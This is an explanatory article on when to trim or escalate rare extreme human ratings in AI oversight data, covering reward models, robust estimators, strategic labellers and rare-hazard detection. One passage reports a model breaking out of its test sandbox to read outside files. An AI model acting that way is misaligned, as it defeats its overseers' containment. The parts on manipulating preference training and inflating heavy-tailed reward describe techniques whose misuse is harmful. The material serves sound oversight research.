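# Rare extreme human judgments in AI oversight data: when to trim and when to escalate

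## What counts as an extreme judgment in AI oversight data?

Oversight data consists of the human judgments that developers use to train, test or monitor an AI system. These judgments come from paid raters who compare answers and score them for harm, specialists who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, employees who fill in surveys, and outside testers who report what went wrong. People who look at the same item often roughly agree. Occasionally, one person gives an extreme judgment, which is far more severe than everyone else's, and the developer has to decide what to do with it.

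Suppose ten raters read one AI answer and score it for harm from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic). Their scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10. The average is 2.3, but without the 10 it would be about 1.4. If the developer counts any score of 5 or more as a vote for "harmful", the answer passes by nine votes to one. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the tenth rater hit the wrong key, holds a much stricter view of harm, or recognised in the answer a step toward something dangerous that the other nine had never heard of.

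The 10 is extreme because it is far from the other nine scores, not because it is the top of the scale. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts (requests to an AI system) for harm from 0 to 100. Ratings varied more on prompts of middling to high harm. One prompt that divided people asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. On a prompt like that, someone who gives a very high score is not alone. In the ten-rater panel, nine scores are within a point of each other and the tenth is eight points away.

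### What developers do with the judgments

Preference labels train reward models. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, each answer has a hidden quality score, its reward *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

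P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A difference of zero gives each answer an equal chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives A an 88% chance. The reward model is a program that estimates these scores. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high estimated scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it started as.

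Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and nine pick A. With no other data, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, which reproduces the nine-to-one split exactly. The reward model ranks A well above B, and the tenth rater's objection only makes the gap smaller than it would have been if all ten had picked A. A choice between two answers also doesn't record how strongly a rater objected. The data would be the same whether the tenth rater found B slightly clearer or thought A could get somebody killed.

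Developers use safety ratings to train classifiers that sort requests and answers into safe and unsafe. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset, for which 12 annotators supplied 86,736 labels, at least three per item. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and the majority decided whether a conversation was labeled safe or unsafe in the dataset.

Developers use testers' notes when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes outside evaluators whose input contributes to the company's risk findings and launch decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* likewise draws on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff surveys can also inform release decisions. Anthropic included a survey of internal use in its autonomy evaluations for Claude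 Opus 4.5.

Incident reports prompt a response to something that has already happened. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it. In the same document, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low", citing uncertainty from earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests. A few incident reports can therefore directly change an official risk estimate, unlike any single preference label.

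### Why labels usually go to a vote

Most labelling projects assume that each item has one true label and that disagreement obscures it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call this unwanted variation "noise". Projects commonly handle it with a "majority wins" rule, which keeps the most frequent label and discards the others. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of this rule in which the rate of wrong labels falls exponentially as the number of raters grows.

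Real panels gain less than that, but they do gain. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, gave AI responses to panels of ten people and asked whether each response broke a stated rule. Individual raters matched the benchmark's own label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it for 82.7% of responses. Ten independent raters, each right 72.6% of the time on every item, would produce a correct majority about 89% of the time. A likely reason for the shortfall is that some responses mislead many raters at once. (A language model wrote the benchmark's labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly measure accuracy.)

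The theory assumes that raters are more often right than wrong about the item they are judging. This is fair for a typical rude or violent answer, but it fails when only a specialist would notice an answer's danger. Adding raters then makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### Five terms for counting alarms

A rater flags an item by marking it as hazardous. A lone flag comes from one rater, or very few, among many who saw the same item. How much weight a flag deserves depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 AI answers are truly hazardous. The base rate, which is the share of items that are hazardous, is then 1 in 1,000. If a rater flags 6 of the 10 hazardous answers, the rater's detection rate is 60%. If the same rater also flags 200 of the 9,990 harmless answers, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, in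 this case 6 out of 206, or about 3%.

A rater who seems careful can therefore be wrong in 97 alarms out of 100, because harmless answers are so much more common. The low base rate in this example is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures describe users, not dangerous answers, but they suggest how rare serious cases can be in ordinary traffic.

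Heavy-tailed error is error in which very large mistakes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution (the bell curve). If a rater's scores are normally distributed around the right value with a standard deviation of one point, a miss of five points or more happens about once in 1.7 million ratings. If one rating in 500 comes from someone who has read the scale upside down, large misses become thousands of times more frequent. A score on the panel that is eight points from its nearest neighbour is therefore almost certainly not ordinary scatter, but either a blunder of this kind or a correct rating.

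### Two tasks for the same ten scores

Developers often want to know how harmful most raters would find this answer. The 10 makes the average a poor measure of that, because it pulls the average up to 2.3, which is higher than every other score. The median, the midpoint of the sorted scores, would be 1.5 whether the tenth rater had given a 10 or a 2. Robust aggregation aims for this stability by combining ratings so that a few extreme values cannot move the result far. One way to do this is trimming, which means removing an extreme value or limiting its weight.

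Finding rare hazards is a different task, and averaging works badly for it. Suppose a danger is so specialised that each rater has only a 10% chance of recognising it. If ten raters work independently, at least one will flag it 65% of the time, but six or more will flag it only about once in 7,000 times. A majority vote would therefore miss practically every hazard of this kind. Acting on any single flag would catch most of them, but would also mean acting on every rater's false alarms. The usual compromise is to escalate the item, which means sending it to a further, better informed review without yet accepting that the flag is right.

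Safety researchers already combine majority votes with rules that let a single flag decide, though they mostly apply the single-flag rule to criteria and not to people. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) has three experts label each response and uses the majority label as the reference answer. Its automated judge checks each response against a list of yes-or-no safety questions, and a single "yes" without an exemption makes the response unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues had three language models label the responses in their dataset. They took a majority vote on safe or unsafe but kept every category of harm that any of the three had named. The single-flag rule works for criteria because one real violation makes a response unsafe however many other rules it respects. Applying the rule to people needs further argument, because one person's objection does not establish that the violation is real.

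*Aegis2.0* also let human annotators report unusual hazards. If no category fit, they could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into nine additional categories, including malware and fraud, so unusual reports expanded the list of hazards even though a vote decided the training label.

A developer can also report both the median and the extreme ratings. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to rate, from 0 to 4, how much help Mythos 5.1 would give someone planning a catastrophic attack. It reported that the biologists' median was 2 and that no expert had yet given any model the top score. It also plotted each expert's rating as a separate dot. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Averaging in that 0 would have lowered the apparent risk. An average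 can hide unusually low or high ratings, but only a high rating could be the sole warning of a hazard.

### Three readings of the lone 10

The simplest explanation for an extreme score is that the rater made an error. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety, and their task was to judge the AI's reply. The researchers fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and found that some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* had said something harmful, even if the AI had replied safely. If the tenth rater on the panel did the same, the 10 is a rating of the user's message instead of the AI's reply. Better instructions and quality control would fix this kind of error.

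Second, the rater may have understood everything but hold a different value or threshold. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined about 20,000 posts, each of which three crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", they had often highlighted the same words. In 58.2% of such pairs, the shared words made up more than half of all the words either rater had highlighted.

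That is decent evidence that the raters were reading the same passage. It is weaker evidence that they disagreed on principle, since pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three raters a two-to-one split may still come from one misreading. The step from "offensive" to "hate speech" is also small. Turning a 2 into a 10 would take a rater who regards a whole type of answer as unacceptable, not just one with a slightly stricter standard. For example, in the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, some people marked a reply unsafe because the AI had changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark. Safety experts had labelled these replies safe, but the written policy did not settle the point. More careful rating will not remove this kind of disagreement. Somebody has to decide what the policy should be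 and, in Liu and colleagues' statistical version of the problem, whether the target is an average preference, a subgroup's preference or something else.

The last reading is that the tenth rater had knowledge the others lacked and so saw something real that they could not. This happens on a small scale in ordinary labelling work. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators sometimes disagreed because one of them did not know an obscure harmful phrase. Domain experts checked the labels in *ExpGuard* (2026), a project on moderation in specialised fields, because annotators without the relevant training often struggle with technical language.

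*DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people. Each of its four raters gave the highest harm scores to categories that matched their own experience of disability. When two raters disagreed about a model's response, a fifth person settled the dispute. This adjudicator judged 57 of the disputed cases harmful and 86 safe, siding with the more alarmed rater about 40% of the time. The overall rate of harm was 17.5% among the agreed cases and 23.6% once the adjudicated cases were included. Because each dispute was between only two raters, and the adjudicator's verdict is itself a judgment, the 40% is little help in estimating how often one rater would prevail against nine. But discarding disputed items can make a model look safer than a second review would find it.

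Disagreement caused by a difference in knowledge is hard to classify as either noise or signal. Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement where a task depends on personal belief and remove it where there is a single true answer. A hidden hazard has a true answer, but the nine on the panel would be the ones who got it wrong, so a majority rule would remove the only correct score.

A rating alone cannot distinguish between these readings, but a comment explaining it sometimes can. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm and let them add comments. One wrote, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." A reviewer can quickly check that comment against the image and see that the rater was reacting to how the picture looks, not what it depicts. However, comments were optional. Only about 17% of the ratings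 had one, and a third of the raters never left any.

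## Why do robust statistical methods discount a lone extreme rating?

Most ratings have no comment, so a developer usually has to decide what to do with the 10 from the numbers alone. The default in robust statistics, which deals with data that contain occasional large errors, is to count the 10 as a high score but give it little or no extra weight for being so far from the rest. The argument for this default starts from how common large errors are.

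Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered estimates of how often recorded data are grossly wrong because of misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes or measurements of the wrong thing. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found that 8–12% of values were grossly wrong. Among seismograph readings, 5% were wrong and another 2% were suspect. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values in a dataset is normal. These figures are more than fifty years old and none come from people judging AI answers, but raters can also measure the wrong thing, for example by scoring the user's message instead of the reply. If each rating had a 5% chance of being a blunder, a panel of ten would contain at least one blunder 40% of the time. At 10%, it would be 65%. Some of these blunders, though not all, will produce extreme scores.

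### How far one value can move an average

Adding some amount to one of *n* values moves their mean by that amount divided by *n*, so a single value can move the mean without limit. If the tenth rater had typed 1,000 instead of 10 and the software had accepted it, the panel's mean would be 101.3. On a scale that stops at 10, one rater in ten can move the mean by at most one point, but that is still as large as the whole spread among the other nine raters.

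Hampel describes two ways to measure this weakness. One is the breakdown point, the share of gross errors needed to make an estimate completely unreliable. It is zero for the mean, since a single bad enough value can ruin an average of any number of values, and one half for the median.

The influence function measures something finer, namely how much the estimate changes when a tiny extra share of the data sits at some value *x*:

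IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)] / ε

Here F is the distribution of the data, T is the estimator, which turns the data into a single number, and δ_x is the distribution with all its probability at *x*. For the mean, the influence of *x* is *x* minus the mean, so a value twice as far from the mean has twice the influence. For the median, the influence is the same for every value above the median.

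### Estimators that limit the 10

The panel's median is 1.5, halfway between the fifth score, a 1, and the sixth, a 2.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of scores from each end and averages the rest. A 10% trim on this panel removes the 10 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight scores average 1.5. The method trims both ends because removing only high scores would bias the result downward.

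The winsorised mean keeps all ten scores but changes the highest and lowest to match their nearest neighbours. The 10 becomes a 2, the lowest 1 stays a 1, and the average is again 1.5.

The Huber estimator comes from work that Huber (1992) set out in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964. It treats ordinary scores as the mean would and puts a cap on the pull of distant ones. The estimate T is the number at which the pulls balance:

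Σ ψ(x_i − T) = 0, where ψ(r) = r if |r| ≤ k, and otherwise ψ(r) = k or −k, matching the sign of r

With a cap *k* of 1.5 points, the five 1s, the four 2s and the capped 10 give 5(1 − T) + 4(2 − T) + 1.5 = 0. The estimate T is therefore about 1.61, and the 10 has the same effect as a score of about 3.1. A very large cap turns this estimator into the mean, and a very small one turns it into the median.

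Hampel preferred to go further and reduce the influence of distant values gradually to zero. One version of his estimator gives no weight to any score more than 9.5 median deviations from the centre, where the median deviation is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The panel's median deviation is 0.5. The rating of 10 is 17 median deviations out, so it gets no weight and the estimate is 1.44, the same as it would be without that rating.

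The next table compares the main options. Its last column replaces one of the 2s with a second 10.

| Summary | Panel as rated | 10 mistyped as 1,000 | Two raters give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3 | 101.3 | 3.1 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% winsorised mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Huber estimator (cap 1.5) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

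With ten scores, a 10% trim can absorb one bad score at either end but not two at the same end. The median can absorb four. The tenth rater's score still affects the median, which would have been 1.0 instead of 1.5 if that rater had given a 1.

### Guarantees for large datasets

Statisticians have proved how accurate some of these methods are when large values are common. Median-of-means, the easiest to follow, splits the *n* values into *k* equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*). A few extreme values can distort the averages of the groups they fall into, but the median stays reliable as long as most groups contain none.

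The proof uses little more than that. Let each group have *m* values, and let σ be the standard deviation of the underlying distribution. Each group average has at least a 3/4 chance of landing within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of the averages can miss by more than this only if at least half of the groups do, and the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8). With about 8 ln(1/δ) groups, the error is therefore no more than

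σ √(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

except with probability δ. The values have to be independent and their variance finite, but they need not be anything like normal.

For the plain mean, under the same assumptions, the best general bound is about σ √(1/(nδ)), which gets much worse as the tolerated failure rate δ shrinks. With 10,000 values and a tolerated failure rate of one in a million, median-of-means with 111 groups is accurate to about 0.21σ, while the bound for the mean is 10σ. Median-of-means has the tighter bound only when the tolerated failure rate is below about 0.6%, so the mean has the tighter bound at ordinary levels such as 5%. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be very heavy-tailed, so this guarantee matters more for quantities without a ceiling, such as reward model scores.

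Median-of-means assumes that every value, however large, is a genuine draw from the distribution. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, also allow an adversary to replace a share ε of the data with any values. They prove that the trimmed mean then has the smallest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. Part of that error depends on ε, and collecting more labels of the same quality will not reduce it.

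The user has to know or guess ε, because the number of values to remove from each end is ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/α)⌉, where α is the tolerated failure rate. With 1,000 ratings, 5% contamination and α = 0.05, the user removes 55 from each end. With a panel of ten, the user would remove at least five from each end, which leaves nobody. The theorem therefore does not support a 10% trim on ten raters. The case for trimming a small panel rests on the breakdown point and on the long-run loss from trimming routinely.

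### Trimming as insurance

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared a rule for rejecting extreme values to fire insurance. A chemist who applies such a rule every day knows that some readings are bad and wants protection from them. Anscombe thought the chemist should therefore judge the rule as a householder judges a policy, by what it costs, how much it covers and how likely a fire is. He thought statisticians had been asking the wrong question in their century-long argument over how improbable a value must be before one may throw it out.

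Anscombe judged a rule for rejecting outliers by how it changes the error in the final estimate. The rule's premium is the percentage by which it increases the variance of the estimate when all the data are good, because it sometimes rejects a good value. Its protection is the reduction in error when a bad value is present. For a large sample with known spread, a rule with a 2% premium rejects any value more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean. On clean, normally distributed data, it discards about one value in 600. It misses a bad value displaced by 5.1 standard deviations about one time in fifty.

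On perfectly normal data, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, while a 10% trimmed mean's is only about 5% higher. But the mean loses efficiency when some values come from a wider distribution. Hampel reports a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which 90% of values come from one normal distribution and 10% from another with three times the spread. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70% of the best achievable, below the median's, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above 95%.

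Hampel also reanalysed a real sample of ten differences in extra sleep between two drugs, which textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, while every robust estimate Hampel tried fell between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% trimmed mean was about half as wide as the one for the plain mean.

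On very small panels, a rule that estimates the normal spread from the same few scores it is testing can miss an outlier, because the outlier inflates the spread and so looks less extreme. For three readings, Anscombe calculated that a rule with a 2% premium rejects the outermost value only if it is 82 times as far from the middle value as the value on the other side is, and called this "utterly useless and absurd". AI labelling often uses three labels per item, so a developer who wants a rejection rule there should estimate the normal spread from many items, not from the three labels alone.

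### Raters who exaggerate on purpose

Some raters may give extreme scores to shift the result. Suppose the tenth rater thinks the answer deserves a 4 and wants the panel's summary to be as close to 4 as possible. If the summary is the mean, an honest 4 gives 1.7 and a dishonest 10 gives 2.3, so exaggerating brings the summary closer to 4. The median is 1.5 either way, and the rater could change it only by giving a score below it, which would move it further from 4.

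The argument requires what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite outcome and likes others less the farther they are from it. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that under this condition nobody gains by misreporting to a median rule. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found that the median is close to the only choice. If people report just their favourite outcome, every efficient rule that treats them alike and can't be gamed amounts to taking a median, possibly after adding some fixed extra ballots. (The result holds exactly for an odd number of raters. Averaging two middle scores leaves a little room for manoeuvre to whoever gave one of them.)

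Preference training is more vulnerable to an extreme rater, because raters influence a whole model and not just one score. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic labeller can make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In the paper's example, one labeller disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that labeller, cares about. The method does not correct for the exaggeration, so the trained model follows it.

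Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any fully strategyproof method with *k* labellers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. As a compromise, they estimate a separate reward function for each labeller, take the median of the estimates one parameter at a time, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. The gain from lying then shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features of the answers. The error bound stays small only if the number of comparisons per labeller grows faster than the square of the number of labellers, which is hard to achieve with thousands of raters.

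The median's resistance to strategic raters also leads it to discount accurate warnings. A 10 from a rater who saw that the answer contains a step toward a weapon moves the median no more than a 10 from a rater trying to sway the result.

### Learning from corrupted preference labels

A preference label has no severity to exaggerate, but carelessness or malice can flip it. Xu, Ye and colleagues studied flips that are more likely on some items than on others, for instance because long answers tire the reader. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), *p* is the probability that an undisturbed rater would give the recorded label, and ε is the probability of a flip on that item. The probability of seeing the recorded label is then

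(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The method estimates ε, the probability that a label was flipped, for each item from features such as the length of the two answers, and trains the language model with this corrected formula. When ε is below one half, the label usually counts for less than it would without the correction. Above one half, training pushes the model toward the answer that the rater rejected. Xu and colleagues prove that with correct flip probabilities and unlimited data, training on corrupted labels produces the same model as training on clean ones.

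To test this, they flipped up to 40% of the labels in two public datasets and measured how often the trained model agreed with clean labels. On one dataset, a small model's agreement fell from 68% to 52% with the standard method, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With the correction, it fell from 73% to 71%. With 40% of labels flipped, a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 79% agreement with the correction and 65% without it.

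These gains are large, but the test favored the method. The researchers generated the flips with a formula based on features of the text, including length, and the method then looked for a pattern involving length. Legitimate disagreement may follow similar patterns. A specialist who objects mainly to long technical answers would produce much the same pattern of labels as a tired rater who misreads them, so the correction could reverse the specialist's labels.

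Extreme values can also do damage later, when the developer trains a language model to get high reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model averages over all answers, so a model can put a little extra probability on a few answers with extremely high scores and incur almost no penalty. Its measured reward then rises sharply, though its real quality may not improve. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty that is larger for such concentrated shifts, and in their experiments the measured reward stayed closer to the true reward. This may be the best argument for limiting extreme values in AI training, because an extreme value in an ordinary survey only distorts an average, while training pushes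 the model towards the answers with extreme scores.

### Distrusting labels while guarding against the worst

None of this forces a developer to aim for good average behaviour. A developer can instead try to make the worst outcomes less bad by maximising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result among the worst fraction α of outcomes. If a system produces ten outcomes and α is 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two worst.

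*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) presents a method that plans for the worst outcomes when some labels may be corrupted. A learner repeatedly acts and receives one label comparing its behaviour with a fixed reference, but an adversary may flip up to *C* of the labels. Before each label arrives, the method measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is. A single label could change the estimated reward more when the behaviour is less familiar, so the method gives the label less weight if the unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold. It then uses the estimated reward to plan for the worst outcomes.

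Ni and Lai prove a bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with the best possible policy. Over *K* rounds, it grows roughly as √(K/α) + C/α, ignoring problem-dependent factors. When α is 0.2, flipped labels add five times as much to this bound as they would if the goal were average performance, because errors about rare bad outcomes matter more when the goal is mainly to avoid such outcomes. In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, the weighted method had about half the regret of an otherwise similar unweighted method (roughly 2,600–2,700 against 5,400–5,500) under all four kinds of attack. The simulated environment was tiny, with nine possible strategies and four final outcomes, and the proofs require a known upper limit on the number of flips.

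The method can discount individual labels and still prepare for disasters, but only for those to which its estimated reward already assigns a low value. It gives the least weight to labels about unfamiliar behaviour, where a new kind of hazard would probably first appear. A single objection from one rater would have little effect, although the same objection from twenty raters would eventually change the estimate.

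### Where the guarantees stop

Except for the CVaR method, the techniques in this section estimate a centre or an average, which a rare hazard barely affects. If one score in 10,000 is a correct 10 and the rest average 1.4, removing every correct 10 changes the overall mean by less than 0.001. A method could delete all of them and still be well within its guaranteed error. Using the plain mean doesn't solve the problem, because a mean of 2.3 looks like a mildly unpleasant answer rather than a possible catastrophe.

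Hampel, one of the founders of robust statistics, wrote that robust methods concentrate on the bulk of the data. He named incomes as a case they don't suit, because a few people really are that rich and anyone who wants the true average has to pay close attention to the tail. Anscombe, another founder, made a similar exception for farm and factory output, where total yield is what matters. If a few answers account for most of the harm an AI system does, that harm may well be more like income than like repeated measurements of one length. Anscombe's premium also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A 2% increase in variance is the right premium for estimating a mean, but when the purpose is to find hazards, the premium should include the hazards that the rule throws away, and no calculation based on clean normal data can show how many there are.

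Defenders of robust statistics rightly reply that a value can be trimmed from an average and still be kept on record. Anscombe thought a correct summary should report outliers alongside the analysis of the remaining data, unless they were certain to be blunders. Hampel wanted computer programs to list outliers separately, and warned in 1973 that more and more data were going through computers without a competent statistician looking at them.

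Robust methods are better than ordinary ones at finding the values worth examining. The usual check measures how many standard deviations each score lies from the mean. On the panel, the 10 pulls the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation to 2.75, so it ends up only 2.8 standard deviations out. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags scores at three would never flag anything. A robust method instead measures each score's residual, its gap from a robust centre such as the median. The 10's residual is 17 median absolute deviations, which makes it easy to spot.

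A developer can therefore publish 1.5 as the panel's typical rating and send the 10 to a reviewer. But a large dataset with Hampel's usual rate of gross errors would contain thousands of large residuals to check. Reviewers couldn't find such cases from preference labels, which don't record how strongly a rater objected.

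## What makes one rater's judgment extreme?

Those large residuals can come from error, a stricter standard or better knowledge, and the cause determines whether they are worth a reviewer's time. Research on all three causes, often done outside AI, suggests that mistakes greatly outnumber correct warnings when hazards are rare, but also that most of a panel can miss a real hazard.

### Slips, careless answers and jokes

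A long form gives raters more chances to make a mistake. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had American raters answer 16 safety questions about each of 350 chatbot conversations. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who accidentally answered "yes" to 1% of questions would therefore mark about 15% of entirely safe conversations as unsafe.

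Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people for this task and excluded the work of 19, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A rater who labels everything unsafe will stand alone on every conversation that nobody else considers unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues included all 123 people when they looked for the rules behind each person's labels. Some of the raters who seemed to be judging the user's message instead of the AI's reply may therefore have been among the careless raters Aroyo and colleagues had excluded.

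Insincere answers are common when people fill in anonymous surveys for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an online survey of volunteers in which 12% of respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with one rounds to zero. In December 2023, another poll of this kind made headlines when 20% of adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same statement to 5,140 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling of home addresses, only 3% of those under 30 agreed.

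Many insincere respondents say "yes" to almost anything. On safety rating forms like the one Aroyo and colleagues used, "yes" means "unsafe", so these respondents would rate almost everything unsafe.

Such people are hard to remove. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of doing it in a survey of 11,114 adults. One was to ask four trap questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly "no". For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. In all, 18% said "yes" to at least one trap question. Removing them cut the share of people who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%.

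A second method kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial list of voters. It discarded 64% of the sample, and the share of habitual yes-sayers among those kept rose to 12%. Many sincere people had declined to give their address, and many insincere ones had supplied details that matched. A developer who screens raters by a trait that only seems to go with honesty, such as agreement with the majority, could also remove mostly good raters.

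Professional raters may not be far more careful than anonymous survey-takers, even though they work under supervision and can lose the job. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 15% of the raters in the DICES project, who were paid contractors. That is not much less than the 18% who failed Mercer's trap questions.

Trap questions are less useful against raters who read carefully. A severe rater gives nearly everything a high score, so their 10 is less surprising than a 10 from someone who rarely goes above 3. A dishonest rater may flag only one topic or one company's model to block it, and rate everything else normally.

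### Why false reports swamp rare events

If one answer in 1,000 is hazardous, a rater who catches every hazard but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will be wrong in about 91% of their flags. In 100,000 answers, that rater would make 100 correct flags and 999 false ones. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the rater could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 1,000.

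In 1997 David Hemenway, a public health researcher, used this kind of arithmetic to explain why surveys can greatly overestimate rare events. In one of his examples, a 1994 poll of about 1,500 American adults, nine people said they had been in contact with aliens from another planet. Scaled up to the whole country, that would be more than a million people.

Hemenway mainly disputed the claim that Americans use guns in self-defence millions of times a year. Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises the work, which concluded that the claim was invalid. The best-known estimate, 2.5 million, came from a telephone survey. According to a National Academies comparison, that survey sampled 4,997 people, and a much larger government survey of crime victims produced an estimate of about 116,000 incidents a year.

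The United States had roughly 190 million adults at the time, so 2.5 million gun users would correspond to about 66 people in the telephone sample, and the government's figure to three. If the government's figure were right, 63 false reports in nearly 5,000 interviews would explain the whole difference.

People who conceal a real incident can't cancel out the false reports. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of another telephone survey, points out that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if everyone who really used a gun in self-defense conceals it. Three real users can hide only their own cases, while any of the other 4,994 people could invent one.

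Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey had produced the high estimate, objected that Hemenway had given no credible evidence of an "enormous problem of false positives". They had a point, because the arithmetic shows how few false reports could produce that estimate but not that anybody made them. The government survey may miss real cases, since it asks about self-defence only after someone has reported being the victim of a crime.

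Settling the matter would have required measuring how often people report things that never happened. Pew's submarine question measured this rate for one group of respondents, because almost none of them could truthfully say "yes". A developer can get a similar figure for its own raters by giving them answers that specialists have already confirmed to be harmless.

### How most of a panel can miss a real hazard

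People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who hardly ever find anything stop looking sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that they also become less willing to say "yes" when unsure, which reduces both their false alarms and their correct detections.

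WBUR (2011) reported an example from one of Wolfe's talks. When 20 bags containing weapons are mixed with 20 harmless ones, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons, but when the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity could account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses.

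Many hazards in AI answers are probably rarer than one in a hundred. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied how well people find targets this rare, using data from millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

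A majority vote makes this drop much worse. If ten people search independently and each has a 70% chance of spotting a target, at least six will report it about 85% of the time. If each has a 27% chance, that falls to about 3%.

Applying this to AI raters requires care. In some simple laboratory searches, people catch many of their own misses if they can take back their last answer, so part of the effect comes from pressing keys too quickly. Reading a paragraph is also different from scanning a picture. Also, a rater who has never heard of a dangerous chemical step will miss it however often it comes up.

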